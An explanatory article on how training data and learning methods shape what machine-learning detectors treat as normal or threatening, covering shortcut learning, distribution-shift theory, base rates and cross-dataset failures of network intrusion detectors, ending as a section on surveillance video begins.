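# How Training Data Shapes What AI Systems Treat as Normal or Threatening, and Whether Narrow Data Generalises

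## How a model acquires a notion of normal and of threat

Spam filters, fraud scores, hospital alarms and chatbots that refuse dangerous requests are machine-learning systems, which learn from examples rather than from written descriptions of an attack or a dangerous illness. Engineers choose the data and a learning method, and the method adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs fit the data. The training distribution is the range of cases in the data and how often each kind occurs. A case is out-of-distribution if the data contained few or no cases like it. Research has found that some models stop applying what they learned when the setting changes slightly, while others apply a narrow lesson to subjects where it doesn't belong.

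The best-known public illustration of the role of training data is Norman, an image-captioning model. Pinar Yanardag, Manuel Cebrian and Iyad Rahwan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presented it in 2018 and named it after the killer in Hitchcock's *Psycho*. According to the project's page, MIT Media Lab's *Norman*, the team trained it on captions from a Reddit forum that documents people's deaths. They then compared its captions for inkblots with those of a standard captioning network trained on MSCOCO, a large collection of captioned everyday photographs. For one inkblot, the standard model produced "a group of birds sitting on top of a tree branch" and Norman produced "a man is electrocuted and catches to death", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The simple reason MIT researchers created world's 1st psychopath AI*.

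Norman proves rather little, because an inkblot has no correct caption and so neither model could be wrong about it. The team offered the comparison as a demonstration and gave no error rate. The biased training data was also narrower than press reports suggested. Kessler (2018) wrote in *MIT Scientists Create ‘Psychopath’ AI Named Norman* that the researchers had exposed the model to grisly images. In an email quoted in *MIT Creates Psychopath AI By Making It Look At A Reddit Forum*, the team explained that it had used only the captions, for ethical and technical reasons. A model whose training text describes little except death will describe death whatever picture it receives. MIT Media Lab concluded that biased data, not the algorithm, is often to blame. That is true of Norman, but as a general rule it leaves out the learning method, which itself determines much of what a model learns.

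### Three kinds of learned normality

An anomaly detector learns from normal examples alone. It scores each new case by its distance from those examples, such as the number of standard deviations from their average or the distance to the nearest one. The engineer then picks a threshold, the score above which the system raises an alarm, usually based on the scores of normal examples. If 99% of them score below the threshold, the false-positive rate (the share of harmless cases flagged) should be about 1%, provided that future harmless cases resemble the old ones.

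This procedure uses no information about threats. The detector measures how unusual something is, and its owner hopes that unusual things are dangerous. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, traces this idea in computer security to a 1980 report by James P. Anderson, who proposed to catch people using others' accounts by looking for activity at abnormal times or in abnormal volume. Such a system will flag an innocent employee who works late, but may miss a thief who works slowly and keeps to office hours.

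A labelled classifier learns from two sets of examples, one marked harmless and one marked threatening, and estimates the probability that a new case belongs with the threats. By Bayes' theorem that probability is

P(threat | x) = π·p(x | threat) / [π·p(x | threat) + (1 − π)·p(x | harmless)]

Here x is the case, π is the share of threats among the examples, and p(x | threat) measures how typical x is of the threats. A case now counts as normal if it resembles the harmless examples more than the threatening ones, allowing for the number of each. A new kind of attack that resembles neither group still receives a probability of being a threat, which may be low. The groups also depend on who labelled the examples, which is a particular problem where labels exist only for cases that somebody chose to investigate.

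During training, a language model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, throughout a large body of text, and training raises the probability of whatever actually came next. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole passage, which is high for text like the training data. The same probabilities can be used to measure how unexpected a passage is. Suppose "viral" is followed by "infection" in 90 of every 100 uses in a set of medical articles, and by "video" in 90 of every 100 uses in a set of social-media posts. A model trained on the articles will give "infection" a probability of about 0.9 after "viral", and a model trained on the posts will give "video" the same probability. A language model has no threshold or label for threats, and probable text can still be harmful. Norman, in effect a language model that also takes an image as input, gave the highest probability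 to text about violent death.

A small invented example shows how much the training set alone can change what a model treats as normal or threatening. To catch employees who steal documents, a company records how many files each person copies per day. Harmless days average 20 files in the accounts office and 60 in the design studio, while days of theft average 80 in both. The counts in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The anomaly detector flags any day more than three standard deviations above the average of its normal examples, and the classifier flags any day it rates as more likely theft than not.

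| Training examples | Anomaly detector flags above | Classifier flags above | Classifier's probability of theft for a 65-file day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts office, as many thefts as harmless days | 50 files | 50 files | over 99.9% |
| Accounts office, 99 harmless days per theft | 50 files | 58 files | 98.8% |
| Design studio, as many thefts as harmless days | 90 files | 70 files | 27% |

Both systems flag a day with 65 copied files if they learned from the accounts office, and neither does if they learned from the studio, although the program is the same. The middle row shows that the proportion of threats in the examples matters as well as the examples' content. For bell curves of equal spread, the classifier's boundary is the midpoint between the two averages plus a correction. The correction is the variance divided by the gap between the averages, multiplied by the natural logarithm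 of the number of harmless examples per threat: 50 + (100/60) × ln 99 ≈ 58. When threats are rarer in the examples, the classifier needs stronger evidence to flag one.

### What the examples leave open

One number describes each case in that example, and the data cover most of its likely values. An image or a document has thousands of numbers or more, and a great many rules will fit the same examples. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures arranged in the same way. When they broke the link between shape and position, its performance fell to random guessing, because it had learned where the objects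 were and nothing useful about their shape.

Position was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no stable link to the thing one wants to detect. The training pictures gave no sign that it was the wrong feature, since a rule based on shape, a rule based on position and a rule that counts white pixels (the moons were smaller) would all have sorted them correctly. The network's inductive bias, the sum of the assumptions built into its design and training, determined which rule it learned. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in an image, could not have taken this shortcut. Networks with different designs can therefore learn different notions of "star" from identical data.

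If a kind of case occurs in use but never in training, no learning method that relies on the training data alone can guarantee correct labels for it, even with more data from the same source. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, gives a short proof. Two worlds could give these cases opposite labels and agree about everything else. The training data would be identical in both worlds, so the method would return the same model. Each answer the model gives to such a case would be right in one world and wrong in the other, so in at least one world it would get at least half of these cases wrong.

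When training data fits more than one rule, neural networks tend to learn a simple one. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts an experiment that Shah and colleagues published in 2020. Each picture joined a handwritten digit to a photograph: a 0 always came with a car, and a 1 always came with a truck. Either half was enough to give the label. The networks' predictions depended entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph changed nothing. Larger networks and several standard remedies made no difference. However, the 2026 paper reports that networks do attend to the photograph under an analysis that treats their leading mathematical components as the most important features. This suggests that such networks can learn more than their ordinary predictions show.

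*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the preference for simple rules by treating learning as a search for the shortest total description of the labels. The total is the number of bits needed to state a rule, plus extra bits for each example the rule predicts imperfectly. Suppose a rule about the background of animal photographs takes 100 bits to state and 0.5 extra bits per example, while a rule about the animal itself takes 1,100 bits to state and 0.1 extra bits per example. With fewer than 2,500 examples, the background rule gives the shorter total description. Beyond that number, the animal rule's better predictions more than make up for the additional bits needed to state it.

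On this account, more data stops a model from relying on a shortcut if the shortcut predicts the training labels less well than the proper feature. If the two predict equally well, as position and shape did for the stars and moons, the shorter rule keeps its advantage however many examples there are. Marty and colleagues also find an upper limit to how much data helps. With enough data, the shortest description may be an elaborate rule that identifies which source an image came from and adjusts the answer accordingly, and such a rule can fail on images from a new source. Their networks switched between features much as the calculation predicted, but the tests used artificial images of coloured, watermarked digits, in which the researchers controlled how useful each feature was.

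Models with the same design, trained on the same dataset, may still behave differently. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained sets of models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets a network's starting values. The models scored about equally on held-out data from the same source, but differently on tests designed to probe particular weaknesses. This happened in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. The paper separates such cases from those in which relying on a shortcut makes a model more accurate on data like its training data. One network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink may reflect things the doctor knew and the photograph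 does not show, so the most accurate possible model for those photographs has to use it, even though that model would be useless for a patient no doctor has yet examined.

Testing on more data from the same source will not reveal the problem in either situation. Training on one dataset and testing on another collected elsewhere, called a cross-dataset test, is more likely to reveal it.

### When the setting changes

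Training data can differ from the data a model meets in use in several ways, which need different fixes. In covariate shift, the inputs change but their meaning does not. If the company's records include job titles and it hires thirty designers, the mix of cases changes, but a designer copying 65 files is as suspicious as before. In label shift, the base rate changes, meaning the share of cases that are real threats. A gang might start bribing staff, making thefts a hundred times more frequent while each theft looks the same as before. In concept shift, the meaning of the label changes. If management forbids copying files to personal laptops, a day's activity that was harmless last month can now be a violation.

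An engineer who learns the new base rate can correct for label shift without retraining by moving the threshold, as in the step from 50 to 58 files in the table. Unlabelled records are enough to detect a change in the inputs. Concept shift may not change the inputs at all, so detecting it requires fresh labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that the most common mistake is to name the type of shift without checking that the part assumed to stay fixed has stayed fixed.

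A threshold set on old normal data may not keep false positives within the intended limit once normal behaviour changes. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (2025) states formally that a classifier that meets a false-positive limit in one setting may exceed it in another. At the invented company, the accounts office's limit of 50 files flags about 0.13% of harmless days in that office, but would flag 84% of harmless days in the studio.

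How large can the total loss be? The standard answer is a bound from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Their running example is a spam filter trained on some users' mail and then given to a new user. The error in the new setting is at most the error in the old one, plus half a divergence between the two settings, plus the combined error of the best single model for both:

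ε_new(h) ≤ ε_old(h) + ½·d(old, new) + λ

Here h is the trained model and ε is its share of wrong answers. The divergence d is twice the largest change, between the old inputs and the new, in how often two models from the same family as h disagree. It requires no labels, and one can approximate it by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The better the classifier does, the greater the divergence. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of old error and new error that any single model in the family can achieve. With an old error of 2%, a half-divergence of 5% and a λ of 3%, the error in the new setting cannot exceed 10%.

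To prove the bound, let h* be the best joint model. Wherever h is wrong on a new case, either h* is also wrong or the two disagree. The error of h* on new cases is part of λ. The rate at which h and h* disagree on new cases can exceed their rate on old cases by at most half the divergence, and on old cases they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

The bound's weakness is that computing λ requires labels from the new setting, and people usually want a bound because they have no such labels. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows how large this unknown term can be. In its example, the old cases are the odd-numbered points along a line, all labelled 0, and the new cases are the even-numbered points between them, all labelled 1. The models allowed are simple cut-offs, which answer 1 below some point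 and 0 above it. Packing the points closer together makes the divergence arbitrarily small. No point ever changes its label, so the shift is a pure covariate shift, and each setting taken alone has a perfect cut-off. Yet a cut-off that is perfect on the old cases gets every new case wrong, with at most one exception. A model can therefore fail in a new setting even when the inputs look alike and the labelling rule stays the same.

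Later theory has tightened the bound without removing this obstacle. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) removes a separate term for training error from one version of the bound, but λ stays because it is unavoidable in the worst case. According to the same paper, a popular repair that gives more weight to old examples resembling the new setting can increase λ without limit while the visible terms improve. Other versions of the bound replace λ with the average disagreement between the old and new labelling rules. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that this fails when new inputs fall outside the range of the old ones. The old data define no rule there, so the term can take any value and no sample can estimate it. The paper's alternative pairs new cases with nearby old ones and compares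 the labels across each pair. It can be computed from data if labels from both settings are available.

The bound also applies to average error, which is a poor measure of a system meant to detect rare events. If one case in 10,000 is a threat, a model that never raises an alarm is wrong 0.01% of the time.

### From a score to an alarm

Two other measures are more common for detectors. Lowering the threshold catches more threats but also flags more harmless cases, and a curve of the detection rate against the false-positive rate shows this trade-off across all thresholds. AUC, the area under that curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen threat scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC depends on both the model and the cases it is tested on. In the invented company, ranking days by number of files copied gives an AUC above 0.999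 in the accounts office and about 0.92 in the studio, where honest work looks more like theft.

AUC does not depend on the base rate, but people who respond to alarms have to take it into account. They need to know the detector's precision, the share of alarms that are correct, which medical papers call positive predictive value. For example, a detector might catch 99% of threats with a false-positive rate of 1%. In a million cases, of which one in 10,000 is a threat, it would find 99 of the 100 threats. It would also flag 1% of the 999,900 harmless cases, producing 9,999 false alarms, or about 100 for each threat found. Its precision would be 99 out of 10,098, just under 1%, even though its AUC would be about 0.9995 if its scores for threats and harmless cases followed bell curves of equal spread.

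Axelsson uses the same figures for a medical test and remarks that the result often surprises people. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring how rare the condition is. As the base rate falls, the same detector's precision drops from 99% when half of all cases are threats to 50% at one in 100 and 9% at one in 1,000. A developer who tests on equal numbers of threats and harmless cases will therefore report a much higher precision than customers get when threats are rare. If one case in 10,000 is a threat, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about one in 10,000, a hundredth of its current rate, for half its alarms to be correct.

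When intrusions are rare, catching more of them does little to make a detector's alarms more reliable. Axelsson imagined a small computer network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records. If a detector caught every intrusive record and wrongly flagged only one harmless record in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms would be correct. If it caught only 70% of intrusive records, the figure would still be 58%. But if it wrongly flagged one harmless record in 1,000, only 2% of its alarms would be correct, even with perfect detection. Axelsson assumed these frequencies, and a low share of correct alarms is tolerable where checking each one takes seconds. On a network with one part-time security officer, however, Axelsson expected that the officer would soon learn to ignore all alarms if most were false.

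## Network intrusion detectors

A network intrusion detector monitors traffic on a computer network and raises an alarm when some of it looks like an attack. Many organisations still rely on signatures, which are descriptions of known attacks that experts write by hand. A signature cannot match an attack that nobody has described yet, so researchers have spent decades trying to build detectors that learn from examples.

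Most of these detectors work on flows, which are summaries of the packets (small units of data) that two computers exchange during one connection. In *Towards Model Generalization for Intrusion Detection*, Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues give the number of packets, the duration and the average packet length as typical entries. Flows take much less space than raw traffic, and software can compute them even for encrypted connections. But two connections with the same counts and timings produce the same record, even if one carried holiday photographs and the other a stolen customer list.

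### Staged traffic and a single class of "normal"

Real traffic contains private information, so organisations rarely publish it, and researchers usually simulate it instead. NSL-KDD is a cleaned-up version of a simulated dataset that the US defence research agency DARPA created for a 1999 contest. It holds 148,517 connections, of which 77,054 are normal. UNSW-NB15, from 2015, was made partly with a commercial traffic generator and has about 2.5 million flows, 2.2 million of them normal.

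The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity made the CIC-IDS2017 dataset by running a network of 14 machines for five days and launching different attacks at set times. A system called B-Profile produced the harmless traffic by imitating patterns extracted from a group of real users (Cantone, Marrocco and Bria, 2024, *On the Cross-Dataset Generalization of Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*). About 2.3 million of the dataset's 2.8 million network flows are harmless. A year later, the institute and a Canadian government agency repeated the exercise with 500 machines in Amazon's cloud to make CSE-CIC-IDS2018.

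All these datasets divide attacks into types but put everything else, including email, video, downloads and automatic software updates, into one class called "normal" or "benign". Attacks are also far more common in the datasets than on a real network, which inflates a detector's measured precision.

The labels contain mistakes too. Cantone and colleagues cite an audit by Liu and colleagues that found errors in 6.67% of the CIC-IDS2017 labels, 7.53% of the labels in the 2018 dataset, and more than 75% of the labels for some attacks. In another audit, Engelen and colleagues rebuilt and relabelled over 20% of the 2017 flows.

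### Sommer and Paxson's objections

In 2010 Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued, in *Outside the Closed World*, that intrusion detection is less suited to machine learning than most tasks. Machine learning is best at recognising things similar to those in its training data. A spam filter learns from plenty of spam and plenty of ordinary mail, whereas an anomaly detector has to find new attacks after learning from normal traffic alone. That works only if the training traffic covers everything normal, and Sommer and Paxson thought normal traffic far too varied for this, even within one network. Errors also do more harm than in product recommendation, because each false alarm takes up an analyst's time and one missed attack can be very damaging. They added that researchers had little public data for testing, and that when a detector flags unusual traffic, the operator still has to work out whether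 it is dangerous.

Sommer and Paxson wanted researchers to keep working on the problem. They recommended building detectors for narrow, well-understood threats and finding out why a detector works before trusting it. Much of the later research uses classifiers trained on labelled data, which avoid the problem of learning from only one class as long as future attacks resemble the labelled ones. The variety of normal traffic is a problem for both kinds of detector.

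Wilkinson and Thomson (2025), in *What Does Normal Even Mean?*, measured that variety in NSL-KDD, UNSW-NB15 and CIC-IDS2017. They removed the attacks and ran two clustering methods, which sort data into groups without using labels. HDBSCAN groups points in dense regions separated by sparse ones and leaves isolated points out. Mean Shift repeatedly moves each point towards the densest area nearby and groups the points that end up together.

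Wilkinson and Thomson set HDBSCAN's minimum group size at 10,000 flows, and it found three groups of normal traffic in NSL-KDD, four in UNSW-NB15 and six in CIC-IDS2017. Smaller minimums produced many more groups. Mean Shift found 75, five and 35 groups in the same datasets, though many were tiny. Agreement between the two methods ranged from 0.37 to 0.68, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Normal traffic is therefore varied, but the number of kinds depends on the method and its settings.

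They then trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, with and without the new subclasses. Confusing one kind of normal traffic with another did not count as an error. Accuracy stayed at 86.8% on UNSW-NB15, 72.1% on NSL-KDD and 99.6% on CIC-IDS2017. One likely reason is that a decision tree already splits data into many small regions, so it can treat email and video differently without separate labels. The experiment did not test whether subclasses would help on a different network, because each model was trained and tested on data from the same dataset.

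### Results on other networks

*An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) examined how researchers get the high scores that are common on CIC-IDS2017. The usual measure is F1, calculated as 2PR/(P + R) from precision P and the detection rate R (the share of attacks caught), so it is high only if both are high. Researchers typically shuffle all the flows and hold some back for testing. But one password-guessing attack can create thousands of nearly identical flows, so shuffling puts some in the training set and others in the test set. Campos reproduced an F1 of 0.997 this way. When he held back whole attack campaigns, the best F1 was 0.596, and that model missed more than half of the attack flows.

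The shuffling was only part of the problem. On a corrected version of the dataset, with better labels and rebuilt flows, the best F1 with whole campaigns held back was 0.949. Campos kept only successful attacks in the corrected version, so the two versions are not perfectly comparable, but the result suggests that bad data caused much of the apparent failure to generalise.

Cantone and colleagues tested whether intrusion detectors work on datasets they were not trained on. They ran 1,728 experiments with four types of classifier on four datasets: CIC-IDS2017, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and a corrected version of each. Models were nearly perfect on the dataset they were trained on, but on the others they mostly did no better than chance, apart from a few combinations of attack and dataset. The failure is striking because the same institute made both original datasets with the same B-Profile method and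 similar attacks.

Two studies from 2026 extended such tests to less closely related networks. In May, *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (Hossain, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used UNSW-NB15 and TON_IoT, a dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices. A random forest trained and tested on the same dataset was 95.08% accurate on UNSW-NB15 and 99.79% accurate on TON_IoT. When it was trained on one dataset and tested on the other, its accuracy was 38.07% on TON_IoT and 39.54% on UNSW-NB15. Part of this drop may be due to using fewer features rather than to the change of network, since the datasets shared only seven features and the same-dataset tests had used every feature in each.

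*Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (Hakim, Uddin and Anich, July 2026) tested four small models meant for factory sensors and controllers. After training on the Edge-IIoTset dataset, the models had an F1 of about 0.97 on it. Without retraining, their F1 fell to between 0.18 and 0.28 on Gotham, a dataset from 104 devices, and to between 0.09 and 0.13 on WUSTL-IIoT-2021, a dataset from an industrial control testbed. Flagging every connection would give an F1 of about 0.19 on Gotham and 0.14 on WUSTL.

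Accuracy and F1 both depend on how common attacks are in the test data, which makes these studies hard to compare. The table below gives the share of attacks and the share of harmless connections that each detector flagged, calculated from the published results. Neither share depends on how common attacks are. A detector with no useful information would flag attacks and harmless connections at the same rate.

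| Study and model | Trained on | Tested on | Attacks flagged | Harmless connections flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campos, random forest | CIC-IDS2017 | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 68% | 11% |
| Campos, random forest | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | CIC-IDS2017 | 40% | 9% |
| Hossain and colleagues, random forest | UNSW-NB15 | TON_IoT | 38% | 62% |
| Hossain and colleagues, random forest | TON_IoT | UNSW-NB15 | 53% | 84% |
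| Hossain and colleagues, logistic regression | UNSW-NB15 | TON_IoT | 99.8% | almost 100% |
| Hakim and colleagues, decision tree | Edge-IIoTset | Gotham | 57% | 56% |
| Hakim and colleagues, recurrent network | Edge-IIoTset | Gotham | 61% | 34% |
| Hakim and colleagues, decision tree | Edge-IIoTset | WUSTL-IIoT-2021 | 98% | 99% |

Some of what Campos's random forest learned from one Canadian dataset carried over to the other, a better result than Cantone and colleagues found. The random forests in the May study flagged harmless traffic more often than attacks. Logistic regression, a simpler method, reached 77.8% accuracy on TON_IoT, but only because it flagged nearly every record and about 78% of the test records were attacks.

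The share of attacks in the test data can also distort comparisons between networks. Hakim and colleagues also ran their tests on a class-balanced sample, as many earlier researchers had done. F1 on WUSTL rose to between 0.39 and 0.53, and WUSTL appeared easier than Gotham instead of harder. The detection rates hardly changed. The published figures imply that attacks made up about 37% of the WUSTL sample, compared with 7.3% of the natural traffic, and this higher share alone made more of the alarms correct.

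### The destination-port shortcut

Every connection to a service such as a website or a file server carries a destination port, a number that identifies which service on the receiving computer should handle it. Websites usually use port 80 or 443, and one common file-transfer service uses port 21. The port is useful information, but a detector can easily come to rely on it as a shortcut.

Suppose researchers stage a password-guessing attack on a file server at port 21, while their simulated staff hardly ever transfer files. Nearly every training flow to port 21 is part of the attack. The model can learn that many short connections with small packets suggest password guessing, or it can learn that port 21 means an attack. The port rule is simpler and fits the training data just as well. It also works on held-back flows from the same week, so the test score is excellent. But the rule flags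 ordinary work on a network where people transfer files every day, and it misses password guessing against services on other ports.

According to Hakim and colleagues, Engelen and colleagues found that the destination port alone was enough for high accuracy on a widely used benchmark. Some researchers remove the most obvious identifying features before training, but they can easily miss one. Cantone and colleagues removed addresses, source ports and timestamps from CIC-IDS2017, but their list of removed features does not include the destination port.

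Hakim and colleagues tried to block the shortcut by replacing exact port numbers with four broad categories (no port, below 1024, 1024 to 49151, and above 49151). The models then relied on the categories instead. For the decision tree, the five most influential features were all port categories and accounted for 83% of feature importance. The most influential was "no destination port", which applied to 40.5% of attack traffic in the training data but only 0.42% of attack traffic in Gotham and 0.09% in WUSTL.

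Ports may not have caused the whole failure. Eight of the models' 16 inputs were port categories, and none described the size or timing of a connection, so the models had little else to learn from. Hakim and colleagues cite Bilal and colleagues, whose models used no ports or addresses and still lost up to 30 percentage points of F1 between industrial datasets.

Other shortcuts are harder to identify. In cross-site scripting, an attacker plants malicious code in a web page, and defenders normally find it by reading the content of web requests. Flow records don't include that content, yet Campos's models caught a surprisingly high share of these attacks in CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Campos suspects that the models learned traces of the attack software, such as its packet timing, and would miss real attacks made with other tools.

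### Known and novel attacks

A detector may also face new attacks on a familiar network. In some of Campos's tests, the held-back campaign used a tool that was absent from the training data. On the original CIC-IDS2017, a classifier that had to name the type of attack recognised only 0.5% of flows from one password-guessing tool after training on another from the same family.

New attacks can be as easy to detect as known ones. *Jev-IDS* (Severo, Quincozes and Dias, 2026) tested JEV, a general-purpose pretrained model that returns probabilities instead of text, on 300 flows from NSL-KDD. Given one labelled example of each broad category of traffic, JEV caught 83.8% of attacks whose specific type was missing from the pool of examples, compared with 79.0% of attacks overall. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, caught about two-thirds as many of the novel attacks, and a random forest trained on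 the same few examples raised 15 times as many false alarms as JEV. A second example per category slightly lowered JEV's F1, from 0.859 to 0.839. The sample is small, and NSL-KDD has been public since 2009, so the pretrained models may already have learned about it.

Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, showed that adding labelled attacks to an anomaly detector's training data can make it worse at finding other kinds of attack. They compared detectors trained on normal data alone with versions also trained on one class of labelled anomalies, with thresholds set to give every detector the same false-positive rate. The data were photographs of clothing, satellite measurements and recordings of misused mobile-phone frequencies, and the pattern was similar across six models.

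The effect depended on how closely the labelled anomalies resembled normal data. In one test on the radio data, where the resemblance was close, adding them raised detection of the labelled type of misuse and a similar one from almost 0 to over 93%, but detection of two dissimilar types fell by more than 50%. In the clothing data, tops were normal. When the labelled anomalies were shirts, which look like tops, the detector got better at finding pullovers and worse at finding some dissimilar items. When they were sneakers, it got better at finding sandals, boots and bags, and lost little elsewhere. Mixing shirts and sneakers improved detection of most classes but still reduced detection of trousers.

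Ye and colleagues' explanation is that separating normal data from anomalies that closely resemble it requires large changes to the scoring rule, which affect other anomalies unevenly. In an invented example of how this can happen, a detector measures how far a connection's duration and size are from normal, in standard deviations, and adds the squares. If both vary independently along bell curves, a threshold of 6 flags about 5% of harmless connections. The detector catches an attack that is 3 standard deviations too long but normal in size, which scores 9, and misses one that is 2.2 standard deviations too large but normal in duration, which scores 4.8.

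The owner now adds labelled examples of the oversized attack. The detector learns that size matters and cuts the weight on duration to a tenth. The threshold for 5% false positives drops to about 4, so the detector now catches the oversized attack but misses the long one, which scores only 0.9. The labels were correct, but they covered only one kind of attack, and the detector became specialised in it.

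Ye and colleagues did not test network flows, so the size of the effect there is uncertain. But the conditions for it are common, because attackers often try to make their traffic look like normal use and defenders have labels only for the attacks they have noticed.

### Learning from harmless traffic alone

A detector trained only on harmless traffic avoids this specialisation and needs no labelled attacks, but it still depends on the network that supplied its examples. Verkerken and colleagues trained four such detectors on harmless flows from one of the Canadian datasets and tested them on the other. They chose this pair because B-Profile generated the harmless traffic in both, so a good model of normal behaviour should have transferred. Accuracy was on average 25.63% lower than when the detectors were tested on the dataset they were trained on.

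Cantone and colleagues describe a 2023 comparison on four other datasets with a similar outcome. One method was an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal flows and flags those it reconstructs badly. Its average AUC fell from 0.97 on the dataset it was trained on to 0.61 on the others. A simpler method based on principal components fell from 0.96 to 0.52, which is close to guessing.

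Harmless traffic also changes over time within a single network. If a company adds a new page or service to its website, the resulting flows may lie outside everything a benign-only detector learned, and it will then flag them all until someone updates it. A labelled classifier might let the same flows through, since they may still look more like ordinary traffic than like any known attack. Benign-only training can catch attacks nobody has labelled, but it carries a greater risk of false alarms whenever the business changes.

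*IDSForge* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to reduce this burden. It learns a separate set of rules for each server, because traffic to one server tends to be more stable than traffic across a whole network. Each rule gives a range for several features, such as an average packet length between 120 and 860 bytes, and the system flags any flow that fits none of the server's rules. Operators mark the false alarms. When there are too many, the system generates artificial harmless flows from its existing rules and retrains on these and the marked flows, so that it can accept the new traffic and still accept the old.

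After training on one day of harmless traffic from CIC-IDS2017, IDSForge reached an F1 of 97.55% on that week's attacks, which rose to 99.65% as Fu and colleagues added more days. The two strongest classifiers trained on labelled traffic reached only 78.57% and 63.29% after two days, when their training data included few of the week's attack types. This is good evidence that training only on harmless traffic helps when new attacks keep appearing, but weaker evidence that it helps when harmless traffic changes, because the same software produced that traffic all week. The updates also rely on the operators' judgement, since the system would learn to accept an attack they wrongly marked as harmless.

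### How far better data helps

Some researchers think training on several networks at once can solve much of the problem. Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti argue for this in *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022) on the grounds that attacks behave in much the same way everywhere, even though every network is unique. For instance, a machine infected with botnet software regularly contacts the server that controls it, whatever else is happening on the network. Examples of attacks from one network should therefore be useful on another. But a detector must also tell attacks from normal local traffic, and a backup program may contact a server just as regularly as a botnet does. Nougnanke, Blanc and Robert agree in *How Dataset Diversity Affects Generalization in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) that the standard datasets are not diverse enough.

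Training on mixed datasets helps on the networks that contributed data. Cantone and colleagues report an experiment by Sarhan and colleagues with two datasets. Models trained on the first scored an average F1 of 87.9% on the second, but those trained on the second scored only 9.36% on the first. Models trained on both averaged 95.63%. However, the test data came from the same two sources, so the experiment shows that a model can learn two networks but gives little evidence of how it would perform on a third. Cantone and colleagues make the same criticism of studies in which organisations trained a shared model without pooling their data.

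More realistic benchmarks give a better idea of how well detectors will perform. *MAWIFlow Benchmark* (Schraven, Windmann and Niggemann, 2025) uses real traffic from a link between Japan and the United States, recorded in January of 2011, 2016 and 2021. A random forest trained and tested on 2021 traffic had an AUC of 0.90, compared with over 0.999 on CIC-IDS2017. When it was trained on 2011 traffic instead, its AUC on 2021 traffic was 0.61. The AUC of a neural network that reads its inputs in sequence fell less, from 0.89 to 0.79.

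Adding 2016 traffic to the 2011 training set slightly raised the neural network's accuracy on 2021 traffic but lowered its AUC, and training on all three years also reduced performance. Another weakness of this benchmark is its labels, which come from four automatic detectors whose alarms another program combines. Traffic that set off no alarm counts as harmless. A model trained on these labels learns to imitate the detectors, including their mistakes. The published results also imply that over 70% of the 2011 and 2021 flows carried some label other than benign, which is far from a realistic rate of attacks.

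Retraining a detector on traffic from the network it will monitor is the most direct remedy. Hakim and colleagues gave their four models increasing amounts of labelled traffic from Gotham. The decision tree did not improve until it had 14,805 examples, when its F1 rose from 0.170 to 0.638. The recurrent network reached 0.585 with 2,961 examples, but fell back to 0.429 with more. A simple feed-forward network barely improved, and a convolutional network did not improve. The comparison somewhat favours the tree, because it was retrained on its original data plus the new examples, while the neural networks were trained further on the new examples alone.

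Even the best of these results was well below the 0.97 on the original network. The extra training data also included labelled attacks. A company installing its first detector can record plenty of its own traffic, but it may have few known attacks to label, and any intrusion it missed will count as normal traffic in the recording.

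## Surveillance cameras and gun detection in schools

Surveillance software, like network detectors, can be built in two ways. Some systems learn what usually happens in front of a camera and flag anything that looks different, a method called video anomaly detection. Others learn from labelled pictures to recognise particular objects, such as handguns. An anomaly detector trained on video of a school entrance may flag a student in a wheelchair if no wheelchair appeared in that video. A gun detector is unlikely to flag the wheelchair, but it may misidentify an umbrella as a gun.

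### Moving a detector to another camera

Researchers often report AUCs above 0.85 for video anomaly detection, but they usually train and test on footage of the same scene. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (Rashidi, 2026) measured what happens when the scene changes, using four public datasets. Ped1 and Ped2 show pedestrian walkways at the University of California, San Diego, where the anomalies are objects such as bikes and carts. Avenue shows a campus in Hong Kong where people occasionally run or throw things, and ShanghaiTech covers several campus scenes. In each dataset, the training footage contains only normal activity, and every test frame has a label.

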